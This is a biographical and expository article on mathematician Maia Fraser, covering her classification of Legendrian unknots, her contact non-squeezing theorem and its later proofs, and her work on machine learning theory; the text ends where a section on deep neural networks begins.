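# Maia Fraser: from contact topology to machine learning at the University of Ottawa

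## Stanford and the classification of Legendrian unknots, 1994 to 2009

Maia Fraser is a mathematician and computer scientist who works on the theory of machine learning and on contact topology, a branch of geometry with roots in optics and mechanics. She earned a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford University in 1994 and another in computer science from the University of Chicago in 2013. Her website lists a job in high-performance computing at Supercomputing Systems AG in Zurich before her Chicago studies and a postdoctoral position at the University of Toronto after them. She is now an associate professor of mathematics and statistics at the University of Ottawa.

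Fraser's Stanford doctorate led to a theorem that completely classifies unknotted Legendrian curves in contact spaces. No type of Legendrian knot had been completely classified before. A journal article with the full proof appeared fifteen years after the thesis.

### Contact structures and Legendrian knots

A symplectic structure on the plane is a rule for measuring signed area, which is positive if a region's boundary is traced in one direction and negative if it is traced in the other. Higher even-dimensional spaces carry similar structures. Symplectic structures come from classical mechanics, where each position coordinate is paired with a momentum. A contact structure is the odd-dimensional counterpart. In three dimensions, it attaches a plane to every point of space, and the planes twist so that no surface, however small, is tangent to them at every point.

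The standard example on three-dimensional space is dz = y dx. Within the plane at (x, y, z), a small step dx in the x direction changes z by y dx, and a step in the y direction does not change z. The planes are therefore horizontal where y = 0 and tilt more steeply farther out along the y-axis. According to Etnyre's *Legendrian and Transversal Knots*, they turn a total of 90 degrees from the origin to infinity.

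Suppose someone walks around a unit square in the coordinates (x, y), always moving within the contact planes, from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0). Only the second leg changes the height, so the walker ends up one unit above the starting point. On a surface tangent to the planes, the walker would return to the starting height, so no such surface exists over the square. The same argument works for any smaller square. The height gained equals the area of the square, so the symplectic structure of the xy-plane is already present in the contact structure above it.

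A Legendrian knot is a closed curve that is tangent to the contact planes everywhere. Its shadow on the xy-plane must enclose zero net area, because otherwise the curve would not close up. An unknot is a curve that bounds an embedded disk, and the simplest Legendrian unknot has a figure eight with equal lobes as its shadow. Topologists usually prefer the shadow on the xz-plane, called the front. The y-coordinate is the slope of the front, so the front determines the curve. A front cannot have vertical tangents, so it has to turn around at sharp cusps. The front of the simplest unknot looks like a lens with a cusp at each end.

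Any knot can be made Legendrian by wiggling it slightly, so every knot type includes Legendrian knots. The tangency condition splits each type into finer classes. Two Legendrian knots are Legendrian isotopic if one can be deformed into the other through Legendrian knots. Such a deformation always extends to a motion of the whole space by contactomorphisms, which are smooth, reversible maps that preserve the contact structure.

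A contact structure in three dimensions is overtwisted if it contains a disk that is tangent to the contact planes all along its edge, and tight if it doesn't. For example, in cylindrical coordinates, the planes cos r dz + r sin r dθ = 0 keep turning as one moves away from the z-axis. At distance π they are horizontal again, so the flat disk of radius π is overtwisted. The standard structure is tight, and Daniel Bennequin showed in 1983 that it differs from this one. Yakov Eliashberg, who introduced the distinction between tight and overtwisted structures, proved that overtwisted ones are flexible, meaning that algebraic topology alone determines them.

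### The theorem and its publication

A Legendrian unknot has two integer invariants. The Thurston–Bennequin invariant, tb, is the number of full turns the contact planes make relative to a spanning disk during one trip around the curve. It can be computed by pushing a copy of the curve slightly off the original, across the planes, and counting with signs how often the copy meets the disk. The rotation number, r, is the number of turns the curve's direction makes inside the planes, relative to a reference direction that extends over the whole disk. Reversing the direction of travel changes the sign of r but does not change tb.

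Both numbers are easy to read from a front. The invariant tb is the signed count of crossings minus half the number of cusps, and r is half the number of downward cusps minus half the number of upward ones. The lens has no crossings and one cusp of each kind, so tb = −1 and r = 0. Adding a zigzag to one strand creates two more cusps of the same kind, which lowers tb by one and raises r by one if the cusps are downward or lowers it by one if they are upward. As an ordinary knot, the curve is unchanged, since the zigzag can be pulled straight. But tb and r have changed, so no deformation through Legendrian curves can remove the zigzag.

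Conversely, the theorem states that two Legendrian knots in a tight contact 3-manifold, each bounding an embedded disk, are Legendrian isotopic if they have the same tb and r.

The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Maia Judith Fraser* page lists Eliashberg as the adviser of Fraser's Stanford thesis, *Classifying Legendrian Knots in Tight Contact 3-Manifolds* (1994). Eliashberg had already proved the case tb = −1, r = 0 and had stated the general result in a 1993 paper, which proved the analogous theorem for curves that cross the contact planes everywhere. The thesis gave the first proof of the general Legendrian theorem. Eliashberg and Fraser published a joint paper in 1998, in the proceedings of a 1995 Montreal conference, but it left out the detailed proofs. They did not publish the full argument until 2009, in *Topologically Trivial Legendrian Knots* in the *Journal of Symplectic Geometry*.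 By then Fraser's address was the National Polytechnical Institute in Mexico City.

Eliashberg and Fraser say that the part on tight manifolds was "essentially written more than ten years ago" but don't say why it stayed unpublished. The last part of the article, on overtwisted structures, is newer and depends on a classification of contact structures on solid tori that Emmanuel Giroux and Ko Honda published in 2000. That classification accounts for the added material, but not for the delay in publishing the older proof.

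### From a disk to a tree

The proof starts from any disk that the unknot bounds. At most points the contact plane cuts the disk in a line, and these lines join into a pattern of curves called the characteristic foliation. The pattern breaks down at isolated points where the disk is tangent to the contact plane. These points are either elliptic, where the curves run out of or into a centre, or hyperbolic, where the curves look like the contour lines around a mountain pass. Each point has a sign, which is positive if the disk and the contact plane face the same way there. Controlling the pattern is useful because it determines the contact structure near the disk, so two knots whose disks carry the same pattern have matching surroundings.

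Eliashberg and Fraser simplify the pattern in stages.

1. They twist the disk along its edge until the special points there alternate in sign, with exactly 2|tb| of them.
2. They clear the interior. An elliptic and a hyperbolic point of the same sign, joined by a curve of the pattern, cancel after a small push of the disk. Repeated cancellation leaves only positive elliptic points (sources) and negative hyperbolic points (saddles).
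3. They trade the saddles for negative elliptic points, so that every special point in the interior is elliptic.

Tightness ensures that the second stage can be completed. If a negative elliptic point had no suitable partner to cancel with, other cancellations would produce a closed curve in the pattern, which cannot happen in a tight structure.

After the second stage, the curves from sources to saddles form a graph of Legendrian arcs on the disk, with a vertex at each source and an edge through each saddle. The disk shrinks onto this graph, so the graph has no loops and is therefore a tree. The third stage gives a similar tree in which neighbouring vertices have opposite signs.

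Legendrian trees are much easier to handle than knots. If two trees have the same shape, including the arrangement of arcs at each vertex, a motion of the space by contactomorphisms carries one to the other, arc by arc. The knot can then slide across its disk until it runs close alongside the tree, so the tree determines the knot.

Quite different trees can share the same tb and r, so one gap remains. To close it, Eliashberg and Fraser draw a front for every tree. Moving an end branch from one vertex to another of the same sign amounts to sliding a zigzag along the front, which a Legendrian isotopy can do. Every front can thus be turned into the single standard front for its tb and r.

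At this point, the thesis instead standardised the pattern on the disk completely and used no fronts, but it needed a stronger lemma, that any two Legendrian knots whose disks carry equivalent patterns are isotopic. That lemma relied on a one-parameter version of results that Eliashberg had stated in 1992 without proof. The 2009 article switched to fronts to avoid this dependence.

### Three curves with tb = −3

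In the standard contact 3-sphere, the standard contact space with one point added at infinity, the theorem reduces classification to finding the possible values of tb and r. An unknot satisfies Bennequin's inequality, tb + |r| ≤ −1, and tb + r is always odd. If tb = −3, then |r| is at most 2 and r is even, so r can only be −2, 0 or 2.

All three values occur, and each comes from adding two zigzags to the lens. Two zigzags that raise r give r = 2, two that lower it give r = −2, and one of each gives r = 0. In each case the front has six cusps and no crossings, so tb = −3 as required. By the theorem, any Legendrian unknot with tb = −3 is isotopic to one of these three, however tangled its front.

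The three also have different trees. A counting formula in the 2009 article implies that, once the interior is clear, the disk has (1 − tb + r)/2 sources and one fewer saddle. This gives three sources joined through two saddles for r = 2, two sources and one saddle for r = 0, and one source with no saddles for r = −2.

The same reasoning gives |n| classes when tb = n. Geiges and Onaran (2013), in *Legendrian rational unknots in lens spaces*, match this number with a count of tight structures on a solid torus. Honda, in the lecture notes *3-dimensional methods in contact geometry*, summarizes the classification by saying that every Legendrian unknot is the lens with some number of zigzags of each kind.

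### Where the two numbers fall short

For other knots, tb and r may not be enough for a classification, and Fraser was also early to study this. In a 1996 paper she described an infinite family of Legendrian knots in a different tight manifold, built by joining two copies of S¹ × S² (a circle times a sphere). They all have the same knot type, tb and r, but she argued that no two are Legendrian isotopic. This does not conflict with the theorem, because the knots have tb = 1, which Bennequin's inequality forbids for an unknot.

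In *The diffeotopy group of S¹ × S² via contact topology*, Ding and Geiges (2009) wrote that the argument had a gap. Fraser performed surgery on each knot, cutting out a neighbourhood and gluing it back differently, and compared the resulting contact structures. But surgery on two different knots produces two different copies of the new space, with no preferred way to identify them, so asking whether the structures are isotopic has no definite meaning. The weaker question of whether some contactomorphism relates them doesn't help, because by construction one always does.

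Ding and Geiges rescue Fraser's examples with a new proof that no two of the knots are isotopic. They describe the family explicitly as the images of one knot under repeated application of a twisting contactomorphism. If two of the knots were isotopic, some power of the twist would deform into a map that fixes a neighbourhood of the first knot. They show that such a map would have to preserve the rotation number of a certain test curve, but the k-th power of the twist changes it by k. Ding and Geiges also say that no such examples were known before Fraser's work, although Fraser's 2009 article with Eliashberg credits the first one to Yuri Chekanov.

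Chekanov's better-known example is in ordinary three-dimensional space. Ozsváth, Szabó and Thurston describe it in *Legendrian knots, transverse knots and combinatorial Floer homology* as two Legendrian versions of the knot 5₂, both with tb = 1 and r = 0, that are not Legendrian isotopic. To distinguish them, Chekanov built a new invariant, an algebra generated by the crossings of the knot's projection onto the xy-plane. Adding one zigzag of the same kind to each knot makes the two Legendrian isotopic.

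### Shortcuts and overtwisted spheres

In *Knots and Contact Geometry*, Etnyre and Honda (2000) classified Legendrian torus knots and figure-eight knots, and called the unknot theorem the only earlier classification of Legendrian knots. They also reproved that theorem in about a page. They used Giroux's theory of convex surfaces, which replaces the full pattern on a disk with a few dividing curves. If tb is below −1, one can use these curves to find a zigzag and remove it. If tb = −1, only one dividing curve is possible, and the knot is unique.

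A much shorter proof was in circulation nine years before the long one appeared. Eliashberg and Fraser acknowledge that shortcuts exist, "at least for knots, in S³", but think their explicit methods may be of more than historical interest. *On the Classification of Legendrian Rational Tangles* (2014) gives some support for this, since it cites the 2009 article along with a 2011 Buffalo thesis that worked directly with characteristic foliations on disks.

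The newer part of the 2009 article concerns overtwisted structures on the 3-sphere, of which there are infinitely many. A knot in such a sphere is loose if the space around it is still overtwisted, and exceptional if removing the knot leaves a tight space. Eliashberg and Fraser prove that exceptional unknots exist in exactly one of these structures. These unknots have invariants tb = n and r = ±(n − 1), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the pair determines the knot up to a contactomorphism of the sphere. The proof uses the space around the knot, which is a solid torus with a tight structure. The Giroux–Honda classification allows at most two such structures for each n, and gluing the knot back in always gives the same overtwisted sphere. The result also corrected the 1998 paper, which had claimed without proof that any knot violating Bennequin's inequality is loose. Every knot on the new list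 is a counterexample.

In his 2025 survey, *Submanifolds in Contact Geometry*, Etnyre lists the unknot first among the knot types that tb and r classify in the standard sphere, followed by torus knots, the figure-eight knot and several later families. He also credits Eliashberg and Fraser with the first classification of exceptional knots, which he now considers important for classifying tight structures on other manifolds. Thomas Vogel later refined their result by classifying the exceptional unknots up to Legendrian isotopy, showing that each pair of tb and r values on the 2009 list belongs to two different knots.

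## Computer science at Chicago and the contact non-squeezing theorem

Fraser earned her second doctorate nineteen years after her first, and public sources account for only part of that time. She gives no dates on her website for the computing job in Zurich or the later postdoc in Toronto. The 2009 Legendrian article lists a Mexico City address for her, but it doesn't show when she arrived there or left.

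Fraser's publication list, *Research*, includes papers on local routing from 2007 on. In local routing, each node of a network passes a message along using only information about its own surroundings. "Local Routing on Tori" appeared in the proceedings of a September 2007 conference in Morelia, Mexico, and a longer version followed in 2008. Fraser also wrote with E. Kranakis and J. Urrutia on the memory that routing needs in networks with one-way links (2008), and with E. Chávez and H. Tejeda on wireless networks (2009). Some of this work stayed close to topology. A torus is the surface of a doughnut, and a 2012 preprint deals with networks drawn on surfaces with any number of holes.

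By 2010 Fraser was at Chicago, where the computer science department issued one of her technical reports that year. Her master's thesis (November 2011) and doctoral thesis (August 2013) were both on the mathematics of machine learning. In Toronto she taught in a joint department of mathematics, computer science and statistics, organized the mathematicians' symplectic seminar and took part in the machine learning group's seminars.

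Fraser began work on contact non-squeezing, the subject of her best-known result after the Legendrian theorem, during her computer science degree. In the acknowledgements of *Contact non-squeezing at large scale in ℝ²ⁿ × S¹* (2016), she thanks Leonid Polterovich for introducing her to the problem and guiding her through several semesters at Chicago. She calls the work "something of a second PhD for me, bringing me back into Mathematics".

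### Size in symplectic and contact geometry

The problem goes back to a theorem that Mikhail Gromov published in 1985 about a ball in an even-dimensional space and an infinitely long cylinder over a disk in one position–momentum plane. No symplectic map can fit the ball into the cylinder if the disk has a smaller radius than the ball. Volume is no obstacle, since the cylinder's volume is infinite. In four dimensions, for example, halving both coordinates of one plane and doubling both coordinates of the other preserves volume and puts a ball of radius 1 into a cylinder of radius 1/2. But this map divides areas in the first plane by four, so it is not symplectic. The relevant size of a ball of radius r is its capacity, πr².

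A non-squeezing theorem seems impossible in contact geometry. In the standard structure dz = y dx, scaling x and y by a number c and z by c² multiplies both sides of the equation by c². The map therefore preserves the contact planes, and it can shrink any bounded region as far as one likes by choosing c small enough.

In *Geometry of contact transformations and domains* (2006), Eliashberg, Kim and Polterovich avoided this problem by replacing the z-axis with a circle of length 1. Rescaling would change the circle's length to c², giving a different space. They studied products of balls with this circle, called prequantized balls.

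Even here, one can shrink a prequantized ball if there is no restriction on what the map does far from the centre. For each positive whole number N, there is a contact-preserving map that turns the ball N times as one travels round the circle and pulls its points inward, so that capacity R becomes R/(1 + NR). This map fits the entire infinite space into a prequantized ball of capacity 1/N, but it moves points at every distance from the centre. Eliashberg and colleagues therefore required a contact squeezing to be a deformation through contactomorphisms that leaves everything outside some bounded region fixed. It must carry the ball and its boundary into the open target, so squeezing a ball "into itself" means making it slightly smaller.

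They found that the answer depends on scale. If both capacities are below 1 and the dimension is above three, one can always squeeze the larger ball into the smaller. If a whole number lies between the two capacities, or equals one of them, squeezing is impossible, even into a prequantized cylinder. They could not decide the case of two capacities above 1, such as 1.5 and 1.2, that lie strictly between the same neighbouring whole numbers.

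Uljarević (2024) explains in *A survey on orderability and contact non-squeezing* that the number 1 comes from the length of the circle. The squeezing uses a loop of contactomorphisms of the sphere around the ball. The loop is positive, meaning that it always moves points to the same side of the contact planes, yet one can deform it into the loop in which nothing moves. Some points have to move backwards at some stage of that deformation. With the right loop and deformation, the backward speed stays as close to 1 as one likes, but it can't be below 1. A prequantized ball of capacity R corresponds to a steady forward rotation at speed 1/R. If R is less than 1, this rotation can outweigh the backward motion, and the deformation of loops becomes a squeezing of the ball.

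In dimension three the sphere is a circle and has no such loop. Eliashberg showed in 1991 that squeezing into a smaller ball is impossible there at any scale.

### From 1.5 and 1.2 to 0.3 and 0.24

Fraser settled the open cases with a version of rescaling that works on a circle. For a whole number k, it sends a point (z, t), where z is the position in the ball and t the position on the circle, to (√k z, kt). This wraps the circle k times around itself and multiplies capacities by k. The map makes the space a k-fold cover of itself, in which k points, spaced 1/k apart along the circle, map to each point.

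With k = 5, a squeezing of capacity 1.5 into capacity 1.2 would lift to a squeezing upstairs of capacity 0.3 into capacity 0.24. The lifted squeezing would be equivariant, meaning that shifting by 1/5 along the circle and then squeezing gives the same result as squeezing and then shifting. Conversely, every equivariant squeezing upstairs comes from one downstairs, so the two problems are equivalent.

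Both new capacities are below 1, so an ordinary squeezing from 0.3 into 0.24 exists in dimensions above three. Fraser proved that if k is prime and ℓ is a whole number below k, no equivariant squeezing takes a capacity above 1/ℓ into a capacity below 1/ℓ. Since 1/4 lies between 0.24 and 0.3, the case ℓ = 4 rules out an equivariant squeezing here.

Suitable numbers exist for any two capacities above 1, because there is always a fraction k/ℓ between them with k prime. Multiplying both capacities by ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives intervals that eventually overlap, so together they contain all large numbers. Since there are infinitely many primes, one of these intervals contains a prime k. The fraction k/ℓ is greater than 1, so ℓ is less than k.

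### The homology argument

Fraser proved the theorem using a form of homology, which turns a geometric object into a list of vector spaces, one for each whole-number degree. The construction starts with basic pieces, each with a degree, and a rule that sends each piece to a combination of pieces one degree lower. Applying the rule twice must give zero. Homology is what remains after pieces linked by the rule cancel. For a surface cut into triangles, the pieces are corners, edges and triangles, the rule sends each piece to its boundary, and the result counts components and holes.

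Contact homology is built from closed orbits. Writing a contact structure as an equation determines a flow across the contact planes, called the Reeb flow, and the homology uses the orbits of this flow that go once round the circle. It is computed by counting certain cylinders that connect these orbits and solve an equation from complex analysis. Contactomorphisms preserve the resulting homology, and if one region lies inside another, there is a linear map from the homology of the smaller region to that of the larger.

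Ordinary contact homology can't distinguish a prequantized ball of capacity 1.5 from one of capacity 1.2. In ℝ²ⁿ × S¹, the homology of a prequantized ball of capacity R is nonzero only in degree −n − 2n[1/R], where it is one-dimensional and [1/R] is the whole-number part of 1/R. For every capacity above 1, that degree is −n. Eliashberg and colleagues could therefore use the homology directly only at capacity 1, and they reached the other whole numbers m by using an m-fold cover. Fraser points out that their covers already had the cyclic symmetry, but they did not use it.

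Her equivariant version builds the symmetry into the homology. If R is greater than 1/k and 1/R is not a whole number, the homology is now one-dimensional in degree −n − 2n[1/R] and in every degree above it. In the five-dimensional space, where n = 2, the homology of a ball of capacity 0.3 (1/R ≈ 3.3) starts in degree −14, and that of a ball of capacity 0.24 (1/R ≈ 4.2) starts in degree −18. Only the smaller ball therefore has homology in degree −18.

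Now suppose that an equivariant contactomorphism ψ squeezes the larger ball into the smaller. It also carries the smaller ball somewhere inside the image of the larger, which gives a chain of three regions:

ψ(0.24) ⊂ ψ(0.3) ⊂ 0.24.

Fraser shows that the map from the homology of the first region to that of the last is an isomorphism in degree −18. But this map passes through the homology of the middle region, which is zero in that degree. A map through zero can't be an isomorphism between one-dimensional spaces, so ψ doesn't exist.

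Eliashberg and colleagues had also used a chain of three regions, with the smaller ball in the middle and a very large ball at the end. That chain does not help in the equivariant setting, because the smaller ball has homology in every degree where the larger ball does, so Fraser had to put the image of the larger ball in the middle.

The condition ℓ < k matters because the orbits come in spheres, and the shift by 1/k rotates each sphere. The calculation needs this rotation to move every orbit, which it does when k is prime and ℓ < k. At ℓ = k, every orbit would stay in place. The condition ℓ < k is equivalent to k/ℓ > 1, so the argument breaks down exactly where squeezing becomes possible.

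### How much room a squeezing needs

Fraser also derived a result about small balls from the theorem. The map with N = 1 described above takes the prequantized ball of capacity 1.5 to one of capacity 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and takes the whole space to a prequantized ball of capacity 1. If the ball of capacity 0.6 could be squeezed into itself within the ball of capacity 1, undoing the map would give a squeezing of the ball of capacity 1.5 into itself, which the theorem rules out. The ball of capacity 0.6 can be squeezed into itself, but any such squeezing must therefore move points outside the ball of capacity 1.

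The 2006 results had only shown that such a squeezing cannot stay inside a region of capacity below 0.75. The known construction needs a capacity slightly above 1.5, and Fraser left the gap between 1 and 1.5 open. She thought closing it from above would take wilder deformations than the 2006 method can produce.

### Credit and dates

Sheng-Fu Chiu gave a full proof of non-squeezing for all capacities above 1 before Fraser did, in the preprint *Non-squeezing property of contact balls* (2014). Chiu followed an idea of Dmitry Tamarkin, who sketched a proof in 2010 and spoke on the subject at Chicago's geometry seminar that year. Chiu used sheaves, which keep track of how local data fit together across a space. Fraser cites Chiu's proof in her own paper, parts of which she wrote in Tel Aviv and Lyon between May and July 2014.

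Her theorem is formally stronger than Chiu's, which excludes squeezing by a deformation. Fraser also excludes "coarse" squeezing, by any contactomorphism that fixes everything far away, whether or not a deformation leads to it. This may add nothing, because nobody knows whether ℝ²ⁿ × S¹ has such a contactomorphism that no deformation reaches. Uljarević lists this as an important open question. Fraser's proof also has the advantage of extending the 2006 method, and her construction carries over to many spaces besides ℝ²ⁿ.

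Fraser credits Polterovich with the plan to attack the problem with an equivariant contact homology, and says that discussions with Tamarkin also inspired it. She took parts of the algebra from Isidora Milin's 2008 Stanford thesis, which used a different cyclic symmetry on the same space. Milin's symmetry is a rotation that fixes the circle at the centre, which makes the cylinder counts harder to justify. Because Fraser's shift moves every point, the standard arguments needed only small changes.

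Fraser's own list dates her article to 2017, but a later paper she wrote with two co-authors dates it to 2016. Both give volume 27 of the *International Journal of Mathematics*, and the article number, 1650107, fits 2016. Chiu's proof was the earlier of the two, but it appeared in print later, as *Nonsqueezing property of contact balls* in the *Duke Mathematical Journal* in March 2017.

### A proof with generating functions

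The later paper, *Contact non-squeezing at large scale via generating functions* (Fraser, Sandon and Zhang, 2023), proves the theorem again without infinite-dimensional analysis. A generating function is an ordinary function of finitely many variables that encodes a contactomorphism. Its critical points, where all its slopes are zero, correspond to the contactomorphism's translated points. The contactomorphism moves these points only along the circle direction and doesn't stretch the contact form there. The function's value at a critical point is the distance the corresponding translated point moves, called the action.

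Sheila Sandon had used this method in 2011 to reprove the whole-number case. It works well at whole numbers because, when the circle is unrolled into a line, any change of coordinates commutes with whole-number shifts. A translated point that moves straight up by 3 therefore still does so in the new coordinates, but one that moves straight up by 1.25 generally does not.

Fraser, Sandon and Bingyu Zhang replace single translated points with chains of k points. Applying the contactomorphism to one point of a chain and then moving back by a fixed distance gives the next point, and doing the same to the last point gives the first. The stretching factors only have to cancel over the whole chain. Starting a chain at its second point gives another chain, so the group Z_k acts on the set of these chains.

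The earlier example also works here. We count only critical points with action above 5 and look at the homology in degree 2nℓ with ℓ = 4. For a ball of capacity R, the equivariant homology in that degree is non-zero exactly when 4R is greater than 5. Since 4 × 1.5 = 6 and 4 × 1.2 = 4.8, it is non-zero for capacity 1.5 and zero for capacity 1.2. It is also non-zero for a ball so large that the supposed squeezing maps it onto itself. The homology map from this large ball to the ball of capacity 1.5 is an isomorphism, but a squeezing would force the map to go through the zero homology of capacity 1.2. Without the symmetry, the homology would vanish again once 3R exceeded 5, so the large ball could not be used for the comparison.

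The new proof gives only the ordinary version of the theorem, so Fraser's coarse version still depends on contact homology. But the paper also repairs a gap in the foundations. Lisa Traynor in 1994, and Sandon after her, had defined the homology of a region as a limit over all suitable maps supported in it. Taking the limit requires a well-defined way to pass from the homology of one map to that of another. A map has many generating functions, and neither had shown that the passage is independent of the choice. Fraser raised the problem on a 2016 poster, and the 2023 paper solves it by working with whole deformations instead of the maps at their ends, which makes the passage canonical.

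The poster also outlined a different generating-function proof that uses no cyclic symmetry. In 2017 Fraser spoke at the Institute for Advanced Study immediately after Chiu. Her talk, *Contact non-squeezing in ℝ²ⁿ × S¹ by other means*, presented contact homology and generating functions as alternatives to sheaves. She and Traynor are developing the poster's approach in a joint paper, which the 2023 article lists as in preparation.

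### Distances between contactomorphisms

While still at Chicago, Fraser worked with Polterovich on a related question, how to measure the distance between contactomorphisms without depending on coordinates. *On Sandon-type metrics for contactomorphism groups* (Fraser, Polterovich and Rosen, 2012) does this by counting full turns of the Reeb flow, on spaces where the flow returns every point to its start after time 1. One path of contactomorphisms lies above another if it is possible to get from the lower to the upper without ever moving points backwards across the contact planes. The size of a path is the smallest whole number k such that the path lies between k turns backward and k turns forward. If one path lies within m turns in either direction and another within n, their composition lies within m + n, so sizes satisfy the triangle inequality.

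This only works if the ordering is consistent, which it isn't on spheres of dimension three or more because the positive loop behind the 2006 squeezing keeps moving forward but counts as no motion. Fraser, Polterovich and Daniel Rosen show that all known coordinate-free distances are bounded on spheres. On other spaces, including odd-dimensional real projective spaces, their distance grows in proportion to the number of times one repeats a suitable motion. The article appeared in the *Annales mathématiques du Québec* in 2018, six years after the preprint.

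### Other spaces

In her non-squeezing paper, Fraser conjectured that coarse squeezing at large scale also fails when certain other symplectic spaces replace ℝ²ⁿ. Uljarević describes the existing general results as somewhat abstract because their conditions are not always easy to check. He also knew of no published results for prequantizations of closed symplectic spaces, which are finite and have no edge. Soon afterwards, Arlove (2024), in *Contact non-squeezing in various closed prequantizations*, proved non-squeezing in lens spaces, which are quotients of spheres by a cyclic rotation, and in a wider class of closed spaces. Sun, Uljarević and Varolgunes (2026), in *Contact Big Fiber Theorems*, found further examples with a different kind of homology.

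Bertelson, Chakravarthy and Sandon (2025), in *Non-squeezing and other global rigidity results in locally conformal symplectic geometry*, moved the problem outside contact geometry. Their spaces look symplectic near every point, but the local area measurements agree only up to a scale factor. The cylinder counts of contact homology are hard to control in these spaces, but generating functions carry over easily. Using generating functions, they defined an ordering, a whole-number distance and a whole-number capacity, and proved a non-squeezing theorem like the one from 2006. They did not treat the cases between whole numbers.

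In *Legendrian barriers in prequantization bundles*, Opshtein (2025) cites contact non-squeezing as evidence that size matters in contact geometry and studies another such effect. In earlier joint work, Opshtein had found Legendrian barriers in the contact 3-sphere. A Legendrian knot sweeps out a cylinder as it moves along the Reeb flow, and any such cylinder that is long enough and doesn't cross itself must hit the barrier. The 2025 paper extends this result to other prequantizations.

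## Research on the theory of machine learning, 2010 to 2025

Machine learning theory studies how well a program can learn an unknown rule, called the target function, from examples. In *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, Poggio and Fraser (2024) give the example of a function that returns 1 if an X-ray image shows a tumour and 0 if it doesn't. The training data are images that people have already labelled.

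The learner starts with a class of candidate functions, such as neural networks of a certain size, and picks one that fits the training data well. It can fail because the class contains nothing close to the target, which is a problem of approximation, or because the search misses a good candidate, which is a problem of optimization. Generalization is the ability of the chosen function to do well on new images, which a good fit to the training images does not guarantee. The sample complexity of a method is the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy. Labels usually cost much more than images, so the number of examples that need labels also matters.

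### Shape and symmetry at Chicago

Fraser came to the theory of machine learning through geometry. The earliest machine learning entry on her University of Ottawa publication list is a 2010 technical report, "Two Extensions to Manifold Learning Algorithms Using α-Complexes". Manifold learning assumes that data with many coordinates lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but they all lie on a single closed curve because only the angle changes. An α-complex helps recover such a shape from scattered points by joining neighbouring points with edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

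Her 2011 master's thesis was "Structural Observations on Neural Networks for Hierarchically Derived Reproducing Kernels". A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A hierarchical kernel builds the score for two images from the scores for their small patches.

A 2012 preprint, "Persistent Homology of filtered covers", belongs to topological data analysis. Persistent homology records which holes and components of a shape survive as the scale changes. Suppose some data points lie roughly on a circle, and a small disk around each point starts to grow. Gaps between neighbouring points soon close, but the hole in the middle lasts until the disks reach the centre. A long-lived hole is therefore likely to reflect the shape of the data rather than noise.

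The title of Fraser's 2013 doctoral thesis, "Group Actions in Topological Data Analysis and Hierarchical Learning", links these subjects through symmetry. A group action is a collection of symmetries of a space, such as the rotations of an image. Her contact non-squeezing proof from the same period also depends on a group action, and in 2015 she applied persistence to contact topology in the preprint "Contact spectral invariants and persistence".

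No public record seems to name Fraser's Chicago adviser. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only her Stanford doctorate, and her short biography mentions the Chicago degree but not the adviser.

### Learning in two steps

In *Multi-step learning and underlying structure in statistical models* (2016), Fraser studied why learning a task in stages can help. The most common case is semi-supervised learning, in which the learner first studies unlabelled inputs and then uses labelled ones. The unlabelled inputs can help only if their distribution carries some information about the rule that labels them, so they would be useless if every rule could occur with every distribution.

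In 2005 Balcan and Blum described the link between rules and input distributions with a separate "compatibility function". Fraser instead starts from a collection of joint distributions, each of which gives the likelihood of every input and the probability that the input's label is 1. The collection itself determines which rules can occur with which input distributions.

Her main theorem concerns collections in which the label depends on the input x only through a simpler description t(x), and the distribution of inputs alone determines t. For example, suppose the inputs lie on an unknown closed curve in the plane, with label 1 along one arc and 0 along the rest, and t(x) is the position of x along the curve. A learner can find the curve from enough unlabelled points, then use a few labels to locate the ends of the arc. A learner that doesn't know the curve can't rule out any labelling, because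 for any finite set of points and any way of labelling them, some closed curve passes through all the 1s and then all the 0s.

To prove a theorem about this, Fraser needed to measure how arbitrary the labels can be. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the candidate functions can label in every possible way, or "shatter". The fat-shattering dimension also requires the functions' values to lie clearly above or below a threshold. Fraser's γ-uniform shattering extends this idea from functions to distributions. The distributions must also spread the inputs evenly enough over the points that those the learner has not seen still contribute substantially to the error.

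A simple case illustrates the lower bound. Suppose a collection shatters 20 equally likely points, each with a definite label, and the learner sees ten labelled examples. At least ten points remain unseen, and the learner can only guess their labels because every labelling is possible. For some distribution in the collection, its average error is therefore at least a quarter. A learner that knows t chooses from a smaller class of rules, which depends on t, and the VC dimension of that class limits the number of labels it needs. The first step therefore saves labels when the collection as a whole is rich but the class of rules is simple once t is known.

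Fraser also applied the theory to symmetries. Suppose an object can appear in an image at 10 horizontal and 20 vertical positions, which makes 200 combined shifts. If a learner deals with all the shifts at once, the number of examples it needs grows with the product, 200. If it first finds features that horizontal shifts do not affect, and then uses them to build features that vertical shifts do not affect either, the number grows with the sum, 30. The paper's result is that, under mild conditions, the number of examples is "additive rather than multiplicative in the size of the subgroups". This generalizes a result that Poggio and co-workers published in 2012.

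Others have since worked on the computing time. *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives an algorithm for kernel methods that handles symmetries without going through them one by one. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* gives a randomized algorithm that first selects a small subset of a known symmetry group. Its running time does not depend on the size of the group, which may be infinite.

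NeurIPS 2016 accepted Fraser's paper and published six anonymous reviews of it. The only reviewer who claimed expert knowledge found the proofs in the main text correct but thought the contribution marginal. This reviewer's main objection was that Fraser compares an ordinary learner with one that knows t exactly, an unrealistic assumption that makes the second learner's advantage unsurprising. The reviewer also thought the lower bound followed a standard argument apart from the new measure, and kept the same verdict after reading Fraser's reply. Another reviewer called the results technically substantial, and a third asked what would happen if the learner had to estimate t from unlabelled data.

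The objection affects only the theorem's upper bound. The lower bound is about learners that don't know t, so it still shows that learning from labels alone can be very inefficient. The upper bound gives the most that a first step could save. Fraser has reason to treat t as something a learner could find, since the distribution of inputs determines it and unlabelled inputs are often easy to get. But the upper bound does not include the unlabelled examples this would take, or allow for small errors in t.

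### Functions built from small parts

Tomaso Poggio works at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, and his 2024 article with Fraser lists the center as the address for both of them. In it, they ask why deep neural networks can learn functions with very many inputs. A neural network alternately multiplies its inputs by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. A shallow network has one nonlinear layer and a deep network has several.

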